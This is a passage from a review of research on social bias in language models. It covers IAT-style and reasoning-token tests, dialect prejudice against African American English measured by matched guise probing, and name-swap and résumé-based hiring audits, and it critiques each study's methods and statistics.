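Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values from post-training, which cover gender and race but not the word "cause". The model might apply them from the start, or it might produce a stereotyped answer and then correct it. Analysing the reasoning text could help to distinguish the two, but they did not do this. They also warn that a reasoning model may score better on this test and still be biased in other ways. They did not run the decision test, so it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.1 would also give women better advice about science when it reasons.

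Other studies suggest that reasoning does not always help. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in a medical setting and found that reasoning did not significantly reduce their associations. Stronger associations also predicted more discriminatory medical decisions. Apsel and Jones cite research in which reasoning made models' answers more biased on some direct tests of bias.

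### Counting the words a model needs

Reasoning models made it possible to build a test that resembles the IAT more closely. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens (short words or parts of words) in the reasoning a model writes before it gives an answer that fits or contradicts a stereotype.

In this version, the prompt sets the pairing instead of letting the model choose it. One prompt lists typical men's and women's names and words for careers and family, and tells the model always to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family. It then gives the name "Steve" and asks for the category, so the correct answer is "career". Another prompt reverses the rule, making "family" the correct answer. In one example, the model used 64 reasoning tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype and 192 when it did not.

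Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with 20 wordings on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Two of the tests are relevant to competence stereotypes, one pairing men and women with maths or the arts and the other with science or the arts. In both, four of the five models used significantly more tokens when the rule linked women with maths or science. The average difference was at least 14 tokens per answer for maths and about 6 or more for science. Under the same rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used 67 fewer tokens for maths and 48 fewer for science.

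The effects were largest in o3-mini, which used an average of 53 percent more tokens across the tests when the rule contradicted the usual association. OpenAI reports this model's token counts only in multiples of 64, which makes individual measurements coarse, but the rounding applies equally to both kinds of rule. The effects in DeepSeek-R1 were generally much smaller.

In this design, the prompt dictates every answer, so a model can't produce the effect by guessing which pairing the user wants, as it could in the Word Association Test. Like that test, though, this one measures a link between men and academic fields and contains no words for ability.

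### Why the extra tokens?

The increase in tokens is not specific to stereotypes. All five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also used more tokens when the rule linked flowers with unpleasantness and insects with pleasantness. The extra tokens may therefore be a response to any instruction that conflicts with the model's usual associations, rather than something the model needs specifically to overcome a stereotype.

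Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, describe a process that would produce this. They found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to keep rechecking if its later reasoning points to a different answer. With "Steve", the guess might be "career" and the rule might require "family", so the model would go over the instructions again. On this account, the extra tokens are still evidence of an association, because an association would have produced the first guess. But they would show that the model is dealing with a conflict between its guess and the rule, rather than resisting the idea of women in maths.

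Lee and Lai link the reversal in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its safety training but leave the cause open. The model's reasoning often turned to the purpose of the task. It brought up bias in 88 percent of its reasoning, compared with less than 4 percent for other models, and mentioned the IAT by name in 16 percent of its answers. This shows that it often recognised the test, but does not explain the reversal. The model mentioned the IAT nearly three times as often when the rule went against the usual association, but it wrote more when the rule matched a stereotype about gender or race.

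They also found that o3-mini mostly refused rules that went against a stereotype and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly refused rules that matched one. Nearly all of these refusals came from the tests on race, which used pleasant and unpleasant words, so they provide no evidence about competence. Every rule in those tests links one group with unpleasantness, so when o3-mini refused a rule that went against the stereotype, it was also refusing to call White people unpleasant. Its refusals therefore may not mean that it resists favourable descriptions of Black people.

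### Do token counts resemble reaction times?

The comparison with the IAT depends on the number of tokens a model uses being a reasonable counterpart to human reaction time. There is good evidence for this on difficult problems. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that in four areas of reasoning, the length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took, both for individual problems and for whole types of task. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found the same relationship in three leading models on a task that involves social judgement, deciding how to moderate online content.

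Researchers disagree about what such a match means. A model might write more about hard problems because it is doing more of the same kind of work as a person, or because it has learned to be wordy about them. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open models at three levels of reasoning effort and found that the level made no difference to how well the models' reasoning matched human reaction times. The reasoning text can also be a poor record of how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a study in which researchers removed half of a model's reasoning and its performance barely suffered. If much of the text is unnecessary, a difference of 14 tokens may have little to do with the difficulty of the task.

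The resemblance to the IAT is looser still, because an IAT leaves people little time to reflect, whereas Lee and Lai did not limit the models' reasoning in this way. Their measure is closer to how long someone deliberates than to how quickly someone reacts, and they suggest repeating the test with a much lower limit on tokens. The result is also hard to call "implicit", since the models write out their reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes names the test.

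Lee and Lai argue that the extra effort could worsen a model's reasoning when a situation contradicts a stereotype, but they did not test this. In their experiment, the extra tokens only delayed an answer the prompt had already specified. They did not check whether a model that needs more tokens to link women with maths also underrates a woman's work in maths.

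## Judging intelligence from dialect

Word-association tests name the groups they compare, or signal them with first names and surnames, and some models identify them as tests of bias. Dialect can signal ethnicity without group labels or personal names. African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE), is a variety of English with its own consistent rules. In "she be drinking", for instance, "be" marks a habit, so the phrase means that she is usually drinking. Standard American English (SAE) is the prestige variety that schools teach. The variety people speak depends mostly on where and with whom they grew up, so it is not evidence of their intelligence.

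People often judge speakers by their dialect. In a 1999 study by Thomas Purnell and colleagues, one speaker phoned the same landlords in Standard American English (SAE), African American English (AAE) and Chicano English. In mostly White areas, the calls in AAE and Chicano English led to far fewer appointments. The experiment used a version of the matched guise technique, which Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960. In this technique, listeners judge recordings in two languages or dialects. If the speaker and the message are the same, any difference in the judgements must come from the way of speaking.

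### Matched guise probing

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to language models and called the result matched guise probing. They posted the study in March 2024, and *Nature* published it later that year.

The method starts with a tweet in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and an SAE translation ("I am so happy..."). The researchers put each version into the same unfinished sentence, for example: A person who says "..." tends to be. They then read off the probability that the model assigns to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. Finally, they compare the two probabilities for each adjective and average the result over all the pairs:

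q(adjective) = average of ln(probability after the AAE text ÷ probability after the SAE text)

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with AAE, a negative score means that it links it more with SAE, and zero means no difference. Here is an invented example for "intelligent" with three pairs of tweets:

| Pair | Probability after SAE | Probability after AAE | Ratio | Logarithm |
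|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 0 |

The average score is −0.37, or a ratio of 0.69, so "intelligent" is typically 31 percent less probable after the AAE version. The logarithm gives halving and doubling equal weight in opposite directions. Because the score is based on a ratio, an adjective does not score higher just because the model uses it often.

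Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 translated pairs and, separately, a sample of unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The unrelated tweets are more realistic, but they differ in topic as well as dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with nine wordings of the prompt.

### Naming the race and hearing the dialect

For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with an explicit mention of race, such as "The Black person is" and "The White person is". These are the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly with Black people or with AAE:

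| Model | Race named | Only dialect as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
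| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4 linked Black people with "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt named their race, and with "ignorant" when only the dialect signalled it. But of the five adjectives GPT-4 linked to the dialect, only "ignorant" concerns the mind, and GPT-3.5's list has no such adjective. GPT-4's list is also less certain than the other models' lists. OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only the five most likely words, so the researchers had to assume that the remaining adjectives were equally probable.

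A separate experiment directly tested the models' judgements of intelligence. The researchers quoted a tweet in a prompt, followed it with "The person's IQ is", and compared the probabilities of "low" and "high". To correct for each model's general preference between the two words, they counted a tweet as "low" if the prompt containing it favoured that word more than a prompt without a tweet did.

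| Model | Low IQ after AAE | Low IQ after SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.7% | 53.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.1% | 60.4% |
| T5 | 72.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 83.0% |

All five differences are statistically significant. Across all the models, the gap was 4.7 percentage points for translated pairs and 10.8 points for unrelated tweets, so differences in topic probably added to the effect of dialect. The 4.7-point gap is the better estimate of the effect of dialect alone.

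### Older than the civil rights movement?

The 37 adjectives come from surveys of Princeton students, so Hofmann and colleagues could compare the models' dialect associations with the students' answers from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. Their agreement score equals 1 if a model's top five adjectives match the students' top five in the same order, and averages 0.16 by chance. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for 1933, 0.30 for 1951, 0.27 for 1969 and 0.23 for 2012. The associations of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 were also closest to the 1933 answers, and none of the four models showed significant agreement with the 2012 answers. Hofmann and colleagues could not include GPT-4, because the comparison needs a full ranking of the adjectives.

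Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' associations with AAE are more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in people. But the human and model results measure different things. The students in the human studies picked traits typical of a named group, and their lists included compliments such as "musical" and "religious". The models' scores measure only how AAE differs from SAE, so a trait that a model links equally with both dialects scores zero. The adjectives also had to be single tokens in every model, which cut the original list from 84 to 37. A fairer test would ask people to judge the same tweets.

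### Jobs for the two speakers

In the next experiment, the models completed sentences about the tweet writer's occupation. Of 84 jobs, those most strongly linked to SAE included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most strongly linked to AAE included cook, soldier and guard. Singer, musician and comedian were also linked more with AAE, which fits a common stereotype of Black Americans as entertainers. On average, the models were about 4 percent less likely to produce a given job title after an AAE text than after an SAE text.

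Hofmann and colleagues then compared the scores with how Americans had rated the jobs' prestige on a scale from 1 to 9. Jobs with an association score 0.1 higher, meaning a stronger link to AAE, were rated about 0.8 points lower in prestige on average. The scores explained 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

The paper reports that the trend holds for every model, but in GPT-3.5 the prestige scores explained only 2 percent of the variation, which is not statistically significant, and the analysis could not be run on GPT-4. So the evidence about prestige comes from the three older models, which were not trained with human feedback. Like the other tests that use jobs, this one measures status more than ability.

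In imagined trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of AAE texts and 62.1 percent of SAE texts. They chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of AAE texts and 22.8 percent of SAE texts.

### What human feedback changed

GPT-3 had no training with human feedback and its successor GPT-3.5 did, so Hofmann and colleagues compared the two. They averaged how favourable people find each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2:

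| Cue | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The difference between the rows grew from 0.93 to 2.08 entirely because associations with named Black people became more favourable; associations with AAE did not change significantly. Larger models had stronger negative associations with AAE than smaller ones, although they were better at predicting AAE text.

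Hofmann and colleagues describe this as models learning to conceal their racism. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that post-training mainly affects situations that resemble its examples, and probably few of those examples ask the model to judge someone's character from their writing. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 can't fully isolate the effect of human feedback, because the two models also differed in their pretraining.

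A small replication suggests that the problem has outlasted these models. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three newer models 15 pairs of sentences and asked for three adjectives from a list of six. These are the numbers of sentences, out of 15, for which each model chose a word about intelligence:

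| Model | Dialect | "intelligent" | "smart" | "brilliant" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAE | 14 | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AAE | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 | SAE | 14 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | AAE | 6 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Phi-4 Mini | SAE | 15 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 Mini | AAE | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 called half or fewer of the AAE writers intelligent, compared with nearly all the SAE writers. However, Llama 3.2 called AAE writers "brilliant" slightly more often, and Phi-4 Mini's answers hardly differed between the dialects. When the only job choices were software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned janitor to 14 of the 15 AAE writers and eight of the SAE writers. The other two models chose software engineer for most writers in each dialect.

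Claude Haiku 4.5 also suggested names such as Jamal and Deshawn for the AAE writers but not for the SAE writers, which is direct evidence that it links the dialect with ethnicity as well as with lower ability. With only 15 pairs, the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Some pairs also differ in more than grammar. For example, "exhausted" in one SAE sentence becomes "tired as hell" in AAE.

### A penalty for AAE or for any non-standard English?

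A model might penalise every departure from textbook English, whoever writes it. Much of its training text is edited prose, and many people treat unusual spelling as a sign of carelessness. The translations of the tweets also change more than the dialect. One AAE tweet contains the n-word, which the SAE version replaces with "a guy", and that word alone could make "rude" more probable. In another tweet, the translator translated "finna", which means "about to", as "finally".

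Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of Black Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives. Each variety or phrase was compared with an SAE equivalent:

| Material | Variety or phrase | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | AAE | 0.029 |
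| Short stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Short stories | Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Tweets | AAE | 0.097 |
| Tweets | SAE with random errors | 0.048 |
| Phrases | "she be drinking" | 0.111 |
| Phrases | "she finna help" | 0.070 |
| Phrases | "fixin to", a Southern form of "finna" | 0.033 |
| Phrases | "he am going", an error that is not part of AAE | −0.005 (not significant) |

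The phrases best address the flaws in the translations, because the phrases in each pair differ in little besides one feature of AAE. All eight features tested strengthened the stereotype, and sentences with several features had a larger effect than sentences with one.

Random errors produced half the effect of AAE, so a general penalty for unusual text could account for a sizeable part of it. Hofmann and colleagues reply that some random errors, such as a missing "is", happen to resemble AAE. They add that the garbled tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets, so a penalty based only on unfamiliarity should have been larger for the garbled ones. This is good evidence for an additional penalty on AAE, at least in these three older models. These controls did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

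Models also penalize other dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues that compared Standard German with German dialects, using texts with the same meaning. The models attributed more negative traits to certain dialects. Stereotypes about Black people can't explain this result, because speakers of regional German dialects are not a racial minority. Regional stereotypes or a general preference for standard language could explain it. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, by Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, native speakers of ten varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found recurring problems in the replies to the eight non-standard varieties.

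Language models can associate different negative traits with different low-prestige dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, put 260 sentences, each in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, into prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate and measured the probabilities of adjectives in ten open models. Both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives compared with SAE. For tenants, AAE raised "unstable" and "shady" most, and Pidgin raised "corrupt" and "lazy". The models were also less likely to call AAE speakers "capable". Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, produced fewer negative adjectives than SAE.

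These differences suggest that the models have learned a separate stereotype for each group, but the measurements are noisy. Pidgin raised "reliable" more than "unreliable", and it raised both "loud" and "quiet", which don't make sense together as a stereotype. The effects were only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change, such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

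Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety is for the models to predict and how negative the adjectives they associate with it are. That would favour the general explanation, but the correlation comes from only four data points, one for each variety, so it can't settle the matter. A model may also understand a text that it finds hard to predict. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that models recognise matched SAE and dialect texts as equivalent in meaning, yet still perform worse on dialect.

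### Rating two tweets side by side

In matched guise probing, a model sees one text at a time, but someone choosing between job applicants compares them. Kondapally and colleagues therefore had models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets both ways. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one that the study calls GPT-4.0-mini, apparently GPT-4o mini. Each rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence and stupidity. These are the average scores for tweets rated side by side, without dialect labels:

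| Model | Trait | SAE | AAE | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intelligence | 3.01 | 2.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stupidity | 1.17 | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.0-mini | Intelligence | 3.13 | 2.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.0-mini | Stupidity | 1.69 | 2.08 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Intelligence | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Stupidity | 1.96 | 2.81 | 1.21 |

The last column shows the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores across tweets. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Kondapally and colleagues divide by the spread of the differences within pairs, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable with these.

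The gaps were smaller when the models rated each tweet alone than when they rated two side by side. For tweets rated alone, Llama's effects for intelligence and stupidity were below 0.5 on the study's own measure. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes, averaged over all 12 traits, rose by about half when it saw both tweets. AAE tweets got a 3 for stupidity 1,366 more times than SAE tweets when rated alone, and 4,458 more times when rated side by side. SAE tweets got a 3 for intelligence 1,746 more times than AAE tweets when rated alone, and 3,447 more times when rated side by side. Two of these differences exceed 2,019 because the counts pool several models or repeated runs.

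This is probably because the two tweets mean the same thing, so a model comparing them has little except dialect to tell them apart. The model could still give both the same scores, which makes this a fairer test than one that forces a choice. But the result may overstate the effect of dialect for real applicants, whose texts also differ in content.

Several details of the experiment could also have affected the comparison. The prompt for a single tweet refers only to its content, whereas the paired prompt labels the two sets of scores "Person 1" and "Person 2". In the paired prompt printed for labelled tweets, SAE comes first, and Kondapally and colleagues do not mention swapping the order. Llama refused to rate about 40 percent of the tweets alone but only 11 percent of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. The gaps in side-by-side ratings were smaller in other versions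 of Llama than in Llama 3.1 8B.

In one exception to the overall pattern, GPT-4.0-mini's average incoherence score in the paired ratings was higher for SAE (2.80) than for AAE (2.22). The study does not explain this, and the two figures may have been swapped by mistake.

### Why a dialect label may increase bias

Kondapally and colleagues also labeled each tweet "SAE" or "AAVE" to tell the models its dialect. They report that the labels made the bias worse, which seems to contradict the finding that GPT-4's associations improved when the prompt named a race.

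Their detailed results are more mixed than that summary. In side-by-side ratings, the labels increased the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. When the models rated tweets alone, the labels reduced the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. SAE tweets rated alone with labels got the lowest intelligence score more often than AAE tweets did.

The increase in the paired ratings may not contradict the earlier finding, because the two experiments gave the models different information:

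| Experiment | Group or dialect named | Dialect text included |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann, race named | "Black" or "White" | No |
| Hofmann, dialect only | Neither | Yes |
| Kondapally, no label | Neither | Yes |
| Kondapally, with label | "SAE" or "AAVE" | Yes |

When Hofmann and colleagues named a race, they removed the tweet, so its dialect could not affect the answer. A dialect label leaves the tweet in place and draws attention to the only difference between the paired tweets. The label also names a dialect rather than a race. Post-training trains models extensively to avoid insulting Black people, but probably much less to rate labelled tweets fairly. The "S" in "SAE" stands for "standard", which could also suggest that the other tweet is worse.

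The distinction is imperfect because the "AA" in "AAVE" stands for "African American". A better test, which neither study ran, would keep the tweets and state the writer's race, with and without naming the dialect.

### Training and prompting against dialect bias

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained Llama to give the AAE version of each tweet the same score it had given the SAE version when that was rated alone. They used 1,376 examples for training and tested the fine-tuned model on others.

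Rating each tweet alone reduced the gaps for about half of the traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, on which the AAE versions had scored higher. The study's introduction lists intelligence among the traits that improved, but its results section lists it among those that got worse. The signs of the effect sizes may have caused the confusion. A gap that disadvantages AAE is positive for intelligence and negative for stupidity, so the same change in effect size can mean a smaller gap for one trait and a larger gap for the other.

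Kondapally and colleagues report larger gaps after fine-tuning in side-by-side ratings of both intelligence and stupidity. The training examples contained only single tweets, which may explain why the benefit didn't carry over to side-by-side ratings. They also added "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation" to the prompt. This reduced some gaps, in some cases by more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied from run to run.

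Ullasci and colleagues found that the effect of instructions meant to reduce dialect bias depends on the model. They used another language model to score each answer's bias from 1 to 10, then compared the averages for African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge content and not dialect cut the difference from 2.03 to 0.67, and the model stopped calling AAE writers "stupid". The same instruction raised the difference in Llama 3.2 from 1.19 to 1.47, and telling Llama to reason step by step about possible bias raised it to 1.95.

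In the most consistent method, one agent wrote an answer, a second criticised it for unsupported assumptions and a third revised it. The difference fell to 0.38 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.51 in Llama 3.2 and about zero in Phi-4 Mini. The judge was also a language model and could share the biases it was scoring, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for measuring how much bias remains.

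## Rating people whose names signal ethnicity or gender

Swapping a person's first name changes only one word of a text, whereas rewriting a tweet in another dialect changes much of its grammar and vocabulary. Economists have long tested employers by swapping the names on résumés. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out matching résumés under typically White and typically Black names, and employers called back fewer of the applicants with Black names.

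*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) applied the method to 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotation means labelling texts, for instance by whether the writer sounds angry or educated. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models for this.

### Nineteen models and 211 introductions

Törnberg created 211 short texts in which people introduce themselves, and inserted first names from a list of 200, with 40 each for White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab people. In one text, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and adds, "Routine suits me fine." The models read the texts and, for each of 39 traits, answered 1 if the trait was more likely than not to be true of the person, and 0 otherwise. This produced about 4 million answers.

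Each comparison paired a minority name with a White name of the same gender in the same text:

gap = share of yes answers for the minority name − share of yes answers for the White name

The average gap for Asian names and "intelligent" was +0.043. In other words, out of every 100 introductions, the models called about four more people intelligent when the name was Asian. These are the average gaps across all 19 models, per hundred judgements:

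| Trait | Asian | Arab | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +4.3 | +3.8 | +3.6 | – |
| Analytical | +1.8 | – | +3.5 | – |
| Competent | −1.9 | – | – | – |
| Confident | −3.6 | – | – | −1.7 |
| Leader | −3.2 | – | −2.3 | – |
| Self-disciplined | −3.1 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −6.0 |
| Hireable | +3.0 | +7.6 | −0.1 | +3.1 |

A dash means that Törnberg's text and tables give no average. The tables cover only traits on which at least one model had a significant gap, and no model had one for Black names and intelligence. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that Black names lower a model's ratings of intelligence. Black names did lower ratings of self-discipline, and they made 15 of the 19 models less likely to call the person an educated speaker (−2.0).

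Törnberg compares the results for Asian names to the "bamboo ceiling", the pattern in which employers regard Asian Americans as clever but pass them over for leadership. The ratings for intelligence, confidence and leadership match this pattern. But all 19 models rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined and 18 rated them as less compliant, the opposite of the stereotype of the diligent, obedient Asian student. Most models also rated them as slightly less competent, although intelligence and competence usually go together in research on stereotypes.

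The intelligence gaps for Arab and Hispanic names are nearly as large as the one for Asian names, although American stereotypes do not portray Hispanic people as unusually clever. One possible reason for these gaps is that Törnberg compared every group with the same 40 White names, which include Dale, Jerry, Peggy and Karen. If the models associate some of these names with older or less educated people, the other groups will seem more intelligent by comparison. The White list could also explain why all four minority groups scored lower on self-discipline. Comparing the minority groups with each other would avoid this problem, and would show hardly any difference in rated intelligence between Asian, Arab and Hispanic names.

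The texts also contain almost no evidence about the traits. Törnberg screened out words related to education, finance and leadership, and a liking for routine doesn't show whether someone is intelligent. The models still had to answer yes or no, so even a slight association with the name could determine the answer. An essay or a full résumé would give them much more evidence.

### How many of the gaps could be chance?

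Nineteen models, 39 traits and four groups make 2,964 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 148 of these would look significant even if names made no difference. Törnberg therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks all the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own threshold:

threshold for rank k = 0.05 × k ÷ 2,964

The procedure finds the largest k whose p-value is below its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, at most about 5 percent of the accepted results should be false alarms. The procedure accepted 116 results, so their p-values were all below about 0.002, and around six of them may be due to chance.

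Only seven of the 76 tests on intelligence remained significant: four for Asian names, two for Arab names and one for Hispanic names. Two findings on other traits were much more robust, with twelve models significantly more likely to call people with Arab names hireable and seven significantly less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined.

Few gaps passed the significance threshold, partly because of sample size. The totals imply about 750 pairs of texts per model, trait and group. If swapping the name changed the answer in 15 percent of pairs, a gap of 4.3 points, the average for Asian names, would have a p-value of about 0.002, right at the threshold. A model with a true gap of that size would then pass only about half the time.

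Agreement between models is better evidence of an effect. For each of the three groups with a published intelligence gap, the gap went in the same direction in 17 of the 19 models. A fair coin tossed 19 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 1,400 attempts. But the models are not independent, because eight come from OpenAI, all 19 probably learned from similar text, and all 19 rated the same names. The agreement makes it likely that models in general respond to these particular names, but the gap in intelligence ratings remains unproven for most individual models.

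### The same introductions in African American English

In a second experiment, Törnberg gave the 19 models 15 introductions in Standard and African American English (SAE and AAE), with the same content and no label for the dialect. The AAE versions used up to nine grammatical features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The gaps were far larger:

| Judgement | AAE minus SAE, per hundred | Models with a lower rate for AAE | Models with a significant gap |
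|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 | 9 |

The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. "Professional tone" is a question about the writing, and a model could reasonably answer that AAE is not the usual style of business correspondence. "Educated speaker" can mean either that someone sounds educated or that they are. When Törnberg asked whether the person had attended university, the gap was only 6.1 points. AAE seems to have affected the models' judgments of how the speaker sounded much more than their guesses about the person's actual education.

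The 17.9-point gap in intelligence ratings is the clearest evidence of a competence stereotype in either experiment, because intelligence is a trait of the person, not of the writing. In Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme model, the difference in grammar reduced the share of people rated as educated speakers from 96 percent to under 1 percent.

These results extend the findings from matched guise probing to much newer models and to direct answers instead of word probabilities. However, Törnberg did not test other non-standard dialects or texts with random errors, so some of the penalty may apply to any informal English. With only 15 texts, the size of the gaps also depends on how heavily those texts use the nine features.

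Having a Black name made the models slightly more likely to call someone hireable, while using African American English (AAE) made them much less likely to. An employer who tested a model only by swapping names would conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants.

### Women's names and ratings of skill

Törnberg compared only names of the same gender, so the study can't show whether models rate women as less intelligent than men. The best available evidence on that question comes from hiring audits. Many of these measure whom a model would interview or what salary it would offer, which concern status, but some ask the model to judge something close to ability.

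In an early audit, *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 to estimate the probability that a named player would beat a man called Greg Baker at chess. They chose this scenario to test assumptions about intellectual capability. Other scenarios covered bargaining, elections, sport and salary offers. In most of them, GPT-4's answers were less favourable for women and for people with typically Black names. The one consistent exception was basketball, where the answers favoured Black athletes.

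Chess is an imperfect test of a stereotype about intellect. Most tournament players are men, so a model that knows only the players' names might rate a woman's chances lower because of who plays chess. In another version, the prompt gave the players' chess ratings, 1800 for the named player and 1600 for Baker. The standard formula for these ratings turns a lead of 200 points into an expected score:

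expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

When the prompt included a relevant number, the model could calculate an answer without using the name, and the differences between groups disappeared in most scenarios. Adding a description in words had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the differences larger.

Audits that use whole résumés have mostly found the opposite result for women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew the experience, education and skills at random from real distributions and then assigned names at random. These are the differences from White men with similar qualifications:

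| Applicant | Difference in score | Difference in the chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Women overall scored 0.45 points higher than men. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so this average difference could mean that about nine women in every 100 scored five points higher than a similar man. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, the difference affects only people whose scores cross that line, which is why the values in the last column are so much smaller.

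The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men. In the original GPT-3.5 results, averaging over gender would nearly hide the penalty for Black men, because Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants.

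In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had models rate how qualified candidates were from 1 to 10, which is closer to a judgment of ability. They tested seven older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés under different names. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14 percent more likely to hire them. Most still recommended slightly lower pay for women, with an overall gap of under three cents per dollar.

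None of these effects is large compared with other influences on a model's answer. In *Fragile preferences*, models chose between two candidates. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o mini picked the woman 54.8 percent of the time and the candidate in its favoured position 92.8 percent of the time.

### When realistic details create a gap

A model can also look fair in a simple test but not in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included a warning against discrimination. When the prompts gave little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

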